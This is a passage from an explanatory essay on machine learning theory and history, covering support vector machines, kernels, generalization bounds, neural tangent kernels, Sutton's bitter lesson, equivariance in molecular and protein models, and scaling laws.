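This is a convex problem. The quantity ‖w‖² forms a bowl, each constraint cuts off part of it with a flat wall, and what remains has a single lowest point. Training on the same examples therefore gives the same boundary, whereas neural networks that start from different random weights usually end up different. In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik (1995) extended the method to classes that no flat boundary can separate. They let some examples violate the margin and added a penalty for the violations, which keeps the problem convex.

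In the solution, w is a weighted sum of training examples, and most of the weights are zero. The examples that count are those at the margin or on the wrong side of it, and they are called support vectors. If α<sub>i</sub> is the weight of example i, the machine classifies a new point x by the sign of

f(x) = Σ α<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub>·x) + b

The training examples enter this formula only through the products x<sub>i</sub>·x, and the same is true of the calculation that finds the weights.

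### The kernel trick

No straight line can separate the cases of exclusive or, the problem that a single perceptron unit cannot solve. Write "on" as 1 and "off" as −1. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the inputs match, get the label 1, and the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) get the label −1. Now replace the two inputs with three features:

φ(x) = (x<sub>1</sub>², √2 x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>²)

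Both matching points move to (1, √2, 1), and the other two move to (1, −√2, 1). A flat boundary halfway between these two positions separates the classes with a margin of √2.

The machine never has to compute the three features. For any two points x and z, multiplying their matching features and adding the results gives

x<sub>1</sub>²z<sub>1</sub>² + 2x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>²z<sub>2</sub>² = (x<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub>)² = (x·z)²

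For x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), the long way gives 9 + 12 + 4 and the short way gives 5², which is also 25. The function K(x, z) = (x·z)² is a quadratic kernel, and the machine simply uses it wherever the formula had x<sub>i</sub>·x. For exclusive or, all four points are support vectors with a weight of 1/8, b is zero, and the formula becomes

f(x) = ⅛ [2(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)² − 2(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)²] = x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>

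This is positive exactly when the inputs match.

The saving grows quickly with the size of the input. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs and 307,720 different products of two inputs, but the quadratic kernel takes only 784 multiplications and a squaring. The popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/L²), corresponds to infinitely many features. Under this kernel, two examples count as similar if the distance between them is small compared with L.

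The method came less directly from theory than its mathematics suggests. In *Data Mining History*, Isabelle Guyon recalls sharing an office at Bell Labs with Vapnik, who had invented a widest-margin algorithm in the 1960s. In 1991 her husband, Bernhard Boser, decided to implement it in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. Vapnik suggested adding products of features. Guyon instead proposed the kernel trick, which she knew from an older algorithm by Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer. Vapnik resisted at first because those three had belonged to a competing team at his institute in Russia, but Boser tried it anyway.

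### What the guarantee covers

A quadratic support vector machine for classifying digits has 307,720 weights, but the standard training set has only 60,000 examples. Dietrich, Opper and Sompolinsky (*Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Networks*) point out that one would expect such a machine to overfit badly. The wide margin between the classes is meant to prevent this.

The argument again uses the VC dimension. With 307,720 features, flat boundaries can label as many as 307,721 points in every possible way, and a VC dimension that large guarantees nothing. But a boundary that has to keep its distance from the points has less freedom. If every example lies within R of the origin in the space of features, and the margin must be at least ρ, the VC dimension is at most R²/ρ² + 1, however many features there are. (Novikoff's limit on the perceptron's corrections contains the same ratio.)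 If R is ten times ρ, the VC dimension h is at most 101. One form of Vapnik's bound then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √( (h(ln(2m/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / m )

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.12. A full proof must also divide δ among the possible margins, because nobody knows the margin until after training. The description-length theorem divides δ among rules in much the same way.

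A Gaussian-kernel machine misclassifies 1.4 per cent of handwritten digits, so a bound of this size is a poor forecast of the error rate. But the bound gave researchers confidence and a reason to prefer wide margins. In a 1996 report, Alex Gammerman, whose department Vapnik had joined, credited the new machines with "very strong generalisation abilities". The report later appeared online as *Machine Learning* (2025).

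The bound also covers the worst case, and actual results can be much better. Cohn and Tesauro (1990), in *Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, trained neural networks on simple functions and measured how the error fell as they added examples. Sometimes it fell in proportion to 1/m, as the bound implied, so ten times as many examples cut it to a tenth. In other cases it fell much faster, at an exponential rate. So even before Boser's experiment, researchers had evidence that networks could do much better than the bound guaranteed.

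### Two bets from 1995

Larry Jackel headed the group at Bell Labs where Guyon, Vapnik and LeCun worked. In 1995 he bet Vapnik that by 2000 people would have a theory, with conditions and bounds, of why big neural networks work well on large datasets. Vapnik would win if nobody had such a theory by then, or if he found it himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

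Both men's predictions were wrong. Nobody had produced the theory by 2000, and people were still using the networks in 2005. Banks had been reading cheques with LeCun's networks since the mid-1990s. LeCun's system at one point read more than 10 per cent of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by Cade Metz quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Vapnik should have won both bets if the lack of a theory were a reliable sign that a method will die out.

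Geoffrey Hinton later gave practical reasons why neural networks had disappointed in the 1990s. Computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. Researchers also started training with connection strengths that were too small, so the corrections that backpropagation sends back through the layers faded. Under those conditions the support vector machine was a sensible choice, because it took less expertise to use, gave repeatable results and often worked better. Someone who cared only about results might well have abandoned neural networks too, so LeCun's claim that a lack of guarantees drove people away is at most a partial explanation.

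### Fixed features and learned features

In his 2007 talk *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun compared the two approaches on images of handwritten digits. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel had an error rate of 1.40 per cent and a convolutional network 0.80 per cent. But networks with two or three layers and no convolution did slightly worse than the kernel machine, at 1.60 and 1.53 per cent, so giving up convexity was not enough to beat it. The convolutional network also had useful knowledge about images built into it. Kernel machines could use such knowledge too, and one that was also trained on slightly distorted copies of the digits matched the convolutional network's 0.80 per cent.

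The difference was much larger on pictures of objects in varying positions against cluttered backgrounds. After training on 291,600 images, the Gaussian-kernel machine misclassified 43.3 per cent of the test images and the convolutional network 7.8 per cent. LeCun then removed the network's last layer and trained a support vector machine on the features the remaining layers computed. This combination misclassified 5.9 per cent.

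Both support vector machines solved a convex problem, and the same theorems applied to both, but their inputs differed. One used a Gaussian kernel on raw images, which compares them pixel by pixel, so two pictures of the same object can seem very different if the object has moved or the background has changed. The other used features the network had learned, which were less sensitive to such changes, and it did better than the network's own last layer. Most of the 43.3 per cent error therefore came from the fixed features. Convexity contributed only indirectly. Learning the features together with the final classifier is a non-convex problem, so researchers who insisted on convexity had to choose the features in advance.

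LeCun was promoting his own networks, and their built-in symmetry must have helped as well as their learning. The 7.8 per cent error also came from a network given images of each object from two cameras. With one camera, the error rose to 20.8 per cent, still less than half the kernel machine's.

Defenders of kernels could cite theorems that their machines can approximate any function. LeCun replied that these theorems leave out how large the machine has to be. For example, a circuit that combines its inputs in stages can use 19 exclusive-or gates to tell whether an odd number of 20 inputs are on. The standard two-layer circuit, which lists every combination of inputs that should switch it on, needs 524,288 entries. A deep machine can therefore be far smaller than a shallow one that computes the same function.

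LeCun wrote on one of his slides that "Theoretical Guarantees are overrated", but he also urged people to look for guarantees aggressively. He credited support vector machines with a lesson for neural networks, which was to make a model much larger than necessary and then restrain it. His claim that theory is wrong whenever it disagrees with evidence is too simple for this case, because people had inferred that neural networks would fail from the lack of a theorem guaranteeing success, not from a theorem that ruled it out.

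LeCun has described his persistence as "a sort of heuristic belief". According to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, he could also point to the digit benchmark, where convolutional networks always had the best results, though support vector machines came close.

The ImageNet competition was a larger test. Entrants trained on about 1.4 million images to classify photographs into 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, with little improvement between the two years. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet. The right category was among its five best guesses 85 per cent of the time, 10 percentage points better than the previous winner. Understanding AI notes that AlexNet's design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million connection strengths,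 compared with 60,000 in one of LeCun's networks from 1998. This fits Hinton's diagnosis. It also means that sceptics in the 1990s were right about the networks they could build, though they wrongly assumed that larger ones would be no better.

### Networks that fit random labels

Once neural networks were outperforming other methods, researchers wanted to know why they generalized. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, directly tested the classical explanation. They took the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard networks on the result. One convolutional network with about 1.65 million parameters learned all the random labels. It classified 9.78 per cent of new photographs correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among ten categories.

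The same network also fitted the true labels perfectly and classified 85.75 per cent of new photographs correctly. It was trained without two of the usual precautions against overfitting: adding altered copies of the photographs and penalizing large connection strengths. Using both raised the figure only to 89.05 per cent. A larger network learned random labels for more than a million ImageNet photographs with 95.20 per cent accuracy.

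These results make the classical bounds uninformative for such networks. If a network can fit any labelling of 50,000 photographs, its VC dimension is at least 50,000. When the VC dimension h equals the number of training examples m, the added term in Vapnik's bound is about 1.3, so the bound rules nothing out, because an error rate can never exceed 1. Fitting one random labelling does not prove that a network can fit them all, but Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples with d features each. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 weights, far fewer than the networks they tested had.

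The network, the training procedure and the number of examples were the same in both runs, yet the gap between training and test error was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. An explanation based only on those three factors would predict the same gap for both runs, so a successful explanation must also take the data into account.

The experiment is consistent with the classical theorems, which never ruled out good results without a guarantee. But *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) shows why no classical bound could cover these networks when labels are noisy. Suppose labeling mistakes make even the best possible rule err with probability q. A network that fits its training data perfectly has a training error of zero and a true error of at least q, so the gap between them never falls below q, however much data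 there is. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found in 2018 that kernel machines can also fit noisy data perfectly and still generalize, so non-convexity is not the source of the puzzle.

### A kernel for very wide networks

In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler found a way to describe some neural networks with kernel theory. Let f(x, θ) be a network's output for the input x when its connection strengths are θ, and let θ<sub>0</sub> be the strengths before training. If training changes the strengths only slightly, then

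f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ<sub>0</sub>) + ∇f(x, θ<sub>0</sub>)·(θ − θ<sub>0</sub>)

Here ∇f(x, θ<sub>0</sub>) lists how much the output responds to a small change in each strength. These responses act as fixed features, and training only chooses how to weight them. The kernel for these features, K(x, z) = ∇f(x, θ<sub>0</sub>)·∇f(z, θ<sub>0</sub>), is the neural tangent kernel. In a wider network each strength needs to change less, and with a suitable starting point the approximation becomes exact as the width goes to infinity. Training with squared error is then a convex problem. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) describes such limits as unique in giving an exact theory of large networks.

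Kernels for infinitely wide networks do not perform as well as the networks people use. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) reports a way to calculate these kernels for convolutional networks. The best kernel classified 77.43 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, 10 percentage points more than earlier pure kernel methods. Convolutional networks of ordinary width still scored 5 to 6 points higher than the corresponding kernels. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) describes an earlier experiment with a setting that could push a network into the range where the kernel approximation holds. That experiment also found a large gap in test performance.

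A likely reason, according to *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022), is that the kernel of a very wide network depends on the network's design and not on the data, whereas narrower networks also learn features. The theory becomes exact by leaving out feature learning, which had accounted for most of the difference on LeCun's cluttered images.

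### Whether older theory covers deep learning after all

Wilson thinks researchers drew the wrong lesson from the random labels. The VC dimension measures everything a class of rules could do. The description-length bound and the related PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the 1990s, depend instead on the rule that training found and on preferences, fixed beforehand, among the possible rules.

In the random-label experiment, a network has to store about 166,000 bits to memorize labels drawn at random from ten categories for 50,000 photographs. With b = 166,000, the added term in the description-length bound exceeds 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. A network trained on true labels can have a much shorter description, which is how researchers obtained the 16.6 per cent limit on its CIFAR-10 error.

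Wilson also reproduces the puzzle without neural networks. One example is a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power. When the data lie on a simple curve, the polynomial uses mostly low powers and predicts well, but it can also pass through every point of pure noise. Gaussian processes, which are probabilistic relatives of kernel methods, behave similarly on CIFAR-10 when some labels are wrong.

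Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that Wilson's appeal to a preference for simple solutions doesn't explain why networks that fit the data should also be compressible in the chosen language. The newer bounds are informative only if they are, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that. Researchers justify the expectation by assuming that real data have a great deal of structure, an assumption the classical argument for simple classes didn't need. Calling the new preference Occam's razor, they argue, makes a substantial claim about the data look like a familiar rule of method.

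The two positions can be reconciled. If a trained network has a short description in a language fixed beforehand, the bound holds without assuming that the world is simple. But nobody could have used the bound to predict that training would produce such a network. The first informative bounds for trained neural networks of realistic size came in 2017, five years after AlexNet and, if they count as the theory Jackel had in mind, 17 years late.

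### Kernels that learn features

Feature learning is what Wilson thinks mainly sets neural networks apart, though kernels can learn features too. In a recursive feature machine, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced, a kernel method first learns a predictor f in the ordinary way. The algorithm then measures how strongly the predictions respond to each input and averages the result over the n training examples:

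M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x<sub>i</sub>) ∇f(x<sub>i</sub>)<sup>T</sup>

The gradient ∇f is taken with respect to the inputs, and M is a table with a row and a column for each input. The next round trains a new predictor using (x − z)<sup>T</sup>M(x − z) as the squared distance between two examples. This repeats for a few rounds. Suppose a prediction rises by 2 for each unit of income and does not depend on shoe size. Then M has a 4 in the entry for income and zeros elsewhere. Two people whose incomes differ by one unit are now 2 apart, whatever their shoe sizes. Each round is still a convex problem, but that guarantee does not extend to the whole sequence of rounds.

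The idea came from studying neural networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that networks learn features by giving more weight to inputs that strongly affect the output, as M does. In networks trained on 121 classification tasks, the pattern of weights in each layer had a median correlation above 0.85 with the corresponding average. They proved the relationship only for simplified cases.

The same 121 tasks used tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a property such as age or price. Recursive feature machines averaged 85.37 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.76 for a fixed kernel of the same type and 82.70 for the neural tangent kernel. Breiman's random forests averaged 81.96, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel 81.81, and neural networks 79.37. Recursive feature machines took 40 minutes to train, compared with 5 hours for the neural networks.

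Learned features can also be the wrong ones. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to recognise whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick, which it did with about 91 per cent accuracy. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22. The network had learned a feature that correlated with lipstick in its training data, and it would fail wherever that correlation did not hold.

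Ordinary kernel machines are limited by their fixed features and by the computation needed to train them, which grows faster than the square of the number of examples. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second problem by dividing the data with a decision tree and training a recursive feature machine on each part. Across 100 tabular regression datasets, this method ranked first against 31 others, including neural networks and tree-based methods. It ranked third across 200 classification datasets.

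*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) also uses these machines to find patterns inside AI models that correspond to particular concepts. Neural networks still do better on some problems, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a modified version of the machines to close the gap on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

Kernels do well roughly where Hinton's account would lead us to expect. He distinguished noisy data with few dimensions and fairly simple structure from images and speech, which have many dimensions and complicated structure. Tabular data mostly belongs to the first group, and even fixed kernels beat neural networks on it in the 121-task comparison. Gaussian processes are also strongest, relative to other methods, on small datasets.

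Many researchers expected support vector machines to keep their lead over neural networks because they had provable guarantees. Support vector machines kept that lead where a fixed measure of similarity suited the data, but lost it on images, where the measure had to be learned. No one could have predicted this from the guarantees, because they applied equally to the support vector machine that misclassified 43.3 per cent of LeCun's images and the one that misclassified 5.9 per cent.

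## Is the bitter lesson a verdict against elegance? Games, speech, vision and proteins

Sutton's bitter lesson is to learn features from data, as LeCun's networks did. His essay favours few assumptions and wide generality, so it isn't obvious which side in his cases was more elegant, although people often take the lesson as a defeat for elegance too.

### Chess and Go

Sutton's first case is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second, and Sutton counts it as a victory for massive search over human understanding of chess.

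The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen points out, in rough notes on Sutton's essay, that Deep Blue also judged positions by about 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge. For example, a rook is worth more when no pawn blocks its column. Deep Blue's builders gave the rook about half that extra value if the blocking pawn might capture an enemy pawn, since the capture would move it off the column. This refinement was critical in the second game of the match. In slides for the chip conference Hot Chips, the designers called chip speed "secondary" and aimed to include every rule for evaluating positions they could find in chess books. Deep Blue therefore shows that search and knowledge worked well together, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Sutton wants to draw from it.

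AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017, is much better evidence for him. The original AlphaGo first learned from the games of strong human players. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and used one neural network instead of two. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these numbers to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The program plays against itself using this search, and training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

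After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version that trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, by 89 games to 11. The researchers also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse.

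AlphaGo Zero was more elegant than its predecessors because it made fewer assumptions. Its successor, AlphaZero, was more general because it also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. The rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero's training used all eight orientations of every position. DeepMind dropped this technique from AlphaZero because chess has no such symmetry. AlphaZero still won 61 per cent of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, though it had also trained on more games.

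In chess, hand-written knowledge lasted much longer. In 2020 Stockfish, a leading chess program, added a small neural network for judging positions, and in 2024 its developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation. Nielsen guesses, without claiming evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. If so, a chess programmer who followed Sutton's advice in 1997 would have had to wait about 20 years for it to work.

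### Speech and images

In speech recognition, Sutton contrasts programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract with the statistical methods, based on hidden Markov models, that beat them. These models treat speech as a series of unseen states that each produce sounds with certain probabilities. They were elegant in their own way, because researchers could derive the most probable sequence of states from probability theory and compute it efficiently. Neural networks later replaced parts of these systems. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues used a deep network to match sounds to states, and their system's word error rate on a test of telephone conversations fell from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent.

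Vision is a harder case for Sutton, because convolutional networks, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, have a symmetry built in. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses attention to let every part of the input draw information from every other part. In 2020 researchers applied it to images by cutting each picture into patches. In *the bitter lesson six years on*, lydianottingham recounts that this vision transformer achieved the best results once it had trained on more than 300 million images. With only about a million images, it did slightly worse than convolutional networks. Convolution was therefore a good assumption that became less valuable as data became plentiful, as Sutton predicts. The result also counts against Vapnik's view that convolution supplied deep learning's one good principle, although the vision transformer still processes every patch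 with the same weights.

### What a rotated molecule should do to a prediction

Symmetry is the kind of built-in structure that people most often call beautiful, and molecules are a good test of it. A computer can describe a water molecule by nine numbers, three coordinates for each of its three atoms. If someone turns the molecule, the numbers change but the chemistry does not. A network that predicts the molecule's energy should give the same answer as before. A network that predicts the force on each atom should give forces that have turned with the molecule:

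f(Rx) = R f(x)

Here x stands for the positions of the atoms, R for a rotation and f(x) for the predicted forces. A function that satisfies this equation for every rotation is equivariant. If the force on an atom is (1, 0, 0) and the molecule makes a quarter turn around the vertical axis, the force must become (0, 1, 0).

Ordinary neural networks do not satisfy the equation. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) give a simple example in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, using a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The operation leaves the arrow (1, 1) unchanged, and a half turn then gives (−1, −1). If the half turn comes first, the operation changes (−1, −1) to (0, 0).

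An equivariant network uses only operations that satisfy the equation, which guarantees the symmetry even for molecules unlike any in the training data. The usual alternative, data augmentation, trains an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the training examples until it learns the symmetry approximately. Augmentation gives no guarantee, but it lets engineers use standard network components. Equivariant operations are often slower on current hardware, and Lippmann and Hamprecht report that equivariant networks can be hard to train at large scale.

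### AlphaFold with and without symmetry

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The approach closest to first principles is to simulate the physics of folding. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) calls this approach "theoretically very appealing", but the simulations needed too much computation, and nobody could model the physics accurately enough.

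AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system, learned from known protein structures and the sequences of related proteins, but its network also had a lot of geometry built in. One part updated its information about pairs of amino acids in triangles, because the distance from amino acid A to amino acid C can't be more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Another part, the structure module, gave each amino acid its own position and orientation. It compared points within these local frames, so turning the whole protein didn't affect the comparison. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2's predictions of the protein backbone had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

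Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that removing most of the structure module's complexity had only a modest effect on AlphaFold 2's accuracy. It had been natural to give symmetry much of the credit for that accuracy. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, whose subtitle asks whether attention and symmetries are all you need, traces the structure module to symmetry principles from physics.

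AlphaFold 3 replaced the module with one that has no built-in equivariance. The new module starts from random atom positions and repeatedly predicts the true positions from noisy ones, a method called diffusion. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, a review of such methods in biology, remarks that the new module drops almost everything people had believed made AlphaFold 2 successful. AlphaFold 3 predicts protein structures more accurately than AlphaFold 2 and also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules.

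The designers gave up one kind of elegance for another, because they wanted a simpler network that would work for any type of molecule. They also left the processing of pairs largely unchanged, which preserved the geometric idea behind the triangles. Losing the guarantee introduced at least a theoretical weakness. According to *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, AlphaFold 3's training rotates each prediction to line up with the true structure before measuring the error. A network that memorised a structure and always produced it in the same orientation would therefore score almost perfectly in training, but could fail completely when it had to generate a structure. An equivariant network cannot do this, because its output turns with its input.

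Diffusion models tend to produce plausible structure where a protein has none. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this problem in AlphaFold 3 by adding training examples predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2. *SimpleFold* (2025) simplifies the design further, using only standard transformer blocks, with no triangles and no separate record of pairs. It came close to established models on standard tests, but most of its roughly nine million training structures were predictions by earlier systems. The simpler models needed less built-in geometry partly because they trained on predictions from more structured models.

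### Does symmetry still pay as computation grows?

AlphaFold 3 changed many things at once, so it can't show how much equivariance alone matters. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate its effect in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*. They simulated rigid objects falling and colliding, then trained a standard transformer and an equivariant network that resembled it as closely as possible to predict where the objects would be a moment later. They varied the training compute from 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

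The equivariant network's error was about half the standard transformer's at every budget. When data were scarce its advantage was larger, but augmentation closed that extra gap if training repeated the examples enough times. If C is the amount of computation, the best achievable errors followed these curves:

standard: 1.03 / C<sup>0.268</sup>  equivariant: 0.14 / C<sup>0.236</sup>

Sutton's argument holds only if the advantage of built-in knowledge shrinks as computation grows. If extrapolated, the fitted curves meet, but only at about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment. The difference between the exponents is also within the margin of error, so the gap may never close. In the range tested, the standard transformer would need roughly 13 times as much computation to halve its error and catch up.

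That advantage may be smaller in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time. The equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, though better software might fix this. The researchers also acknowledge that they studied only one problem and two types of network.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a result even less favourable to Sutton. They trained four types of network to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using up to 34 million examples. The error fell as a power of computation, with an exponent of 0.14 for a network without rotational symmetry and 0.40 for eSEN, the network with the richest treatment of rotation. At those rates, ten times as much computation removes about 28 per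 cent of the first network's error and 60 per cent of eSEN's. The advantage of symmetry therefore grew with scale, including when they measured training time on identical hardware. Training an ordinary network with a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not improve its exponent.

However, their network without symmetry was not a transformer, because they had found transformers unstable on this task. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) successfully trained one on data from the same collection. They gave a standard transformer only the atoms' types and coordinates and some overall properties such as charge. With a billion parameters and the same amount of training computation as eSEN, it was about as accurate on some measures.

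The transformer had also learned some of the structure that physicists usually build in. In its early layers, the attention between two atoms fell roughly with the square of the distance, as electrostatic forces do. It dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, where designers of other networks commonly set a cutoff by hand. The two studies may therefore disagree partly because of how well each team chose and trained its ordinary network, the same problem with comparisons that Recht had described.

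Newer work has not settled the matter. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) takes a middle course, using a training objective that encourages a transformer's internal features to become equivariant. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) describes a network that learns the symmetry from data and matches or beats published reference models on several molecular properties, while using less computation to make predictions. Its violations of symmetry shrank as the network grew and had little effect on most of the quantities of interest. Lippmann and Hamprecht call the overall evidence conflicting and advise against a rule of always or never building equivariance in. They cite experiments in which augmentation was better with little data and one form of built-in equivariance improved faster as data grew, the reverse of what most people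 expect.

All these networks retain one exact symmetry: the order in which the atoms are listed makes no difference. A transformer has this property automatically unless its designers add information about order. A molecule of 20 atoms has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible orderings, far too many to cover with augmented copies, whereas three angles can describe any rotation. This suggests that building in a symmetry matters most when there are too many transformations to learn from examples.

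### Scaling laws

The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* argues that carefully designed, mathematically principled networks have brought only marginal improvements, while larger models and datasets have brought remarkable new abilities. Yet the case for larger models rests partly on an elegant regularity. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error of language models falls as a power of their size, their data and the computation used to train them. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the result is close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. Later researchers often wrote such a law as

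L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

where L is the error, N the number of parameters (connection strengths) and D the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. E is the error that no model could remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments.

Training a language model takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget C a larger model has to train on less text. At the best division, increasing N by 1 per cent reduces the error as much as increasing D by 1 per cent, so αA/N<sup>α</sup> = βB/D<sup>β</sup>. Replacing D with C/(6N) shows that the best N grows in proportion to C<sup>a</sup>, where a = β/(α + β), and the best D in proportion to C<sup>1−a</sup>.

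Kaplan and colleagues put a at about 0.73, which means that someone with ten times the computation should use a model about 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a was close to 0.5, so the model and the text should each grow about 3.2 times. They tested this with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same computation.

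Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model and normally falls to its lowest value by the end of training. Kaplan's group had lowered it on the same long schedule for all their models and had estimated the results of shorter training from measurements taken partway through. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the models looked worse than they would have after a short run with its own schedule. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh chose a training method without a fixed schedule to avoid this problem.

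In 2024, however, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the original exponent and found that the schedule was not the main cause. They traced the error to leaving out the computation in the network's last layer, using a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and failing to tune other settings to each model's size. Kaplan's measurements had fitted a straight line very well, and the good fit gave no sign that the slope was biased.

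The law's general form has held up better than any particular exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that model size and data should also grow about equally for molecules, whichever of their networks they used. But in Brehmer and colleagues' collision experiments, the exponent a was 0.29 for the standard transformer and 0.68 for the equivariant one. Anyone who relies on the law therefore still has to measure the exponent for the problem at hand.

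### Objections to the lesson

Sutton's cases count against only some kinds of elegance. AlphaGo Zero and the vision transformer succeeded with fewer assumptions and greater generality, but both gave up some symmetry or some human understanding of the problem. Nielsen thinks the appeal of understanding misleads researchers, because they confuse the approach they would enjoy with the one that would work best.

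Nielsen nevertheless objects to Sutton's claim that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, because it gives no guidance unless it says whether that means five years or a hundred. He also thinks Sutton's choice of examples favours the lesson. Nobody builds an operating system or a pocket calculator by deep learning, and better algorithms have sped up factoring whole numbers more than faster computers have. He suspects that combinations of knowledge and computation often beat either alone, as they did in Deep Blue.

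Some of the best counterexamples come from science. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in lattice field theory, which studies quantum fields on a grid of points, are nearly hopeless for deep learning unless the network enforces their symmetries. In many of these problems, the symmetry allows a separate transformation at every grid point, so the number of possibilities grows much as the number of orderings of atoms does. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, also quoted by Nielsen, suggests that the lesson applies mainly where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This would explain why hand-written rules about speech were easier to beat than the symmetries of physics. Rezende also lists protein folding as a success for built-in knowledge, but AlphaFold 3 has made it a weaker example.

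Sutton doubts that language models follow his bitter lesson. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. They don't need hand-written rules, as Cyc did, but they learn from text that people wrote. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, as AlphaGo Zero overtook programs trained on human games, and he would count that as another instance of the bitter lesson. But developers also train language models by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, so a single model can now learn from both human knowledge and experience.

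## Can mathematical derivation produce methods that last in deep learning?

Researchers found scaling laws by measuring models, but they used mathematical derivations to design some of the most widely used methods in deep learning. Other widely used methods began with a good result and a doubtful explanation, or no explanation. We can't tell from a few famous methods how often derivations succeed, but we can see which parts of a derivation later experiments supported.

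### Diffusion models and the weights that Ho dropped

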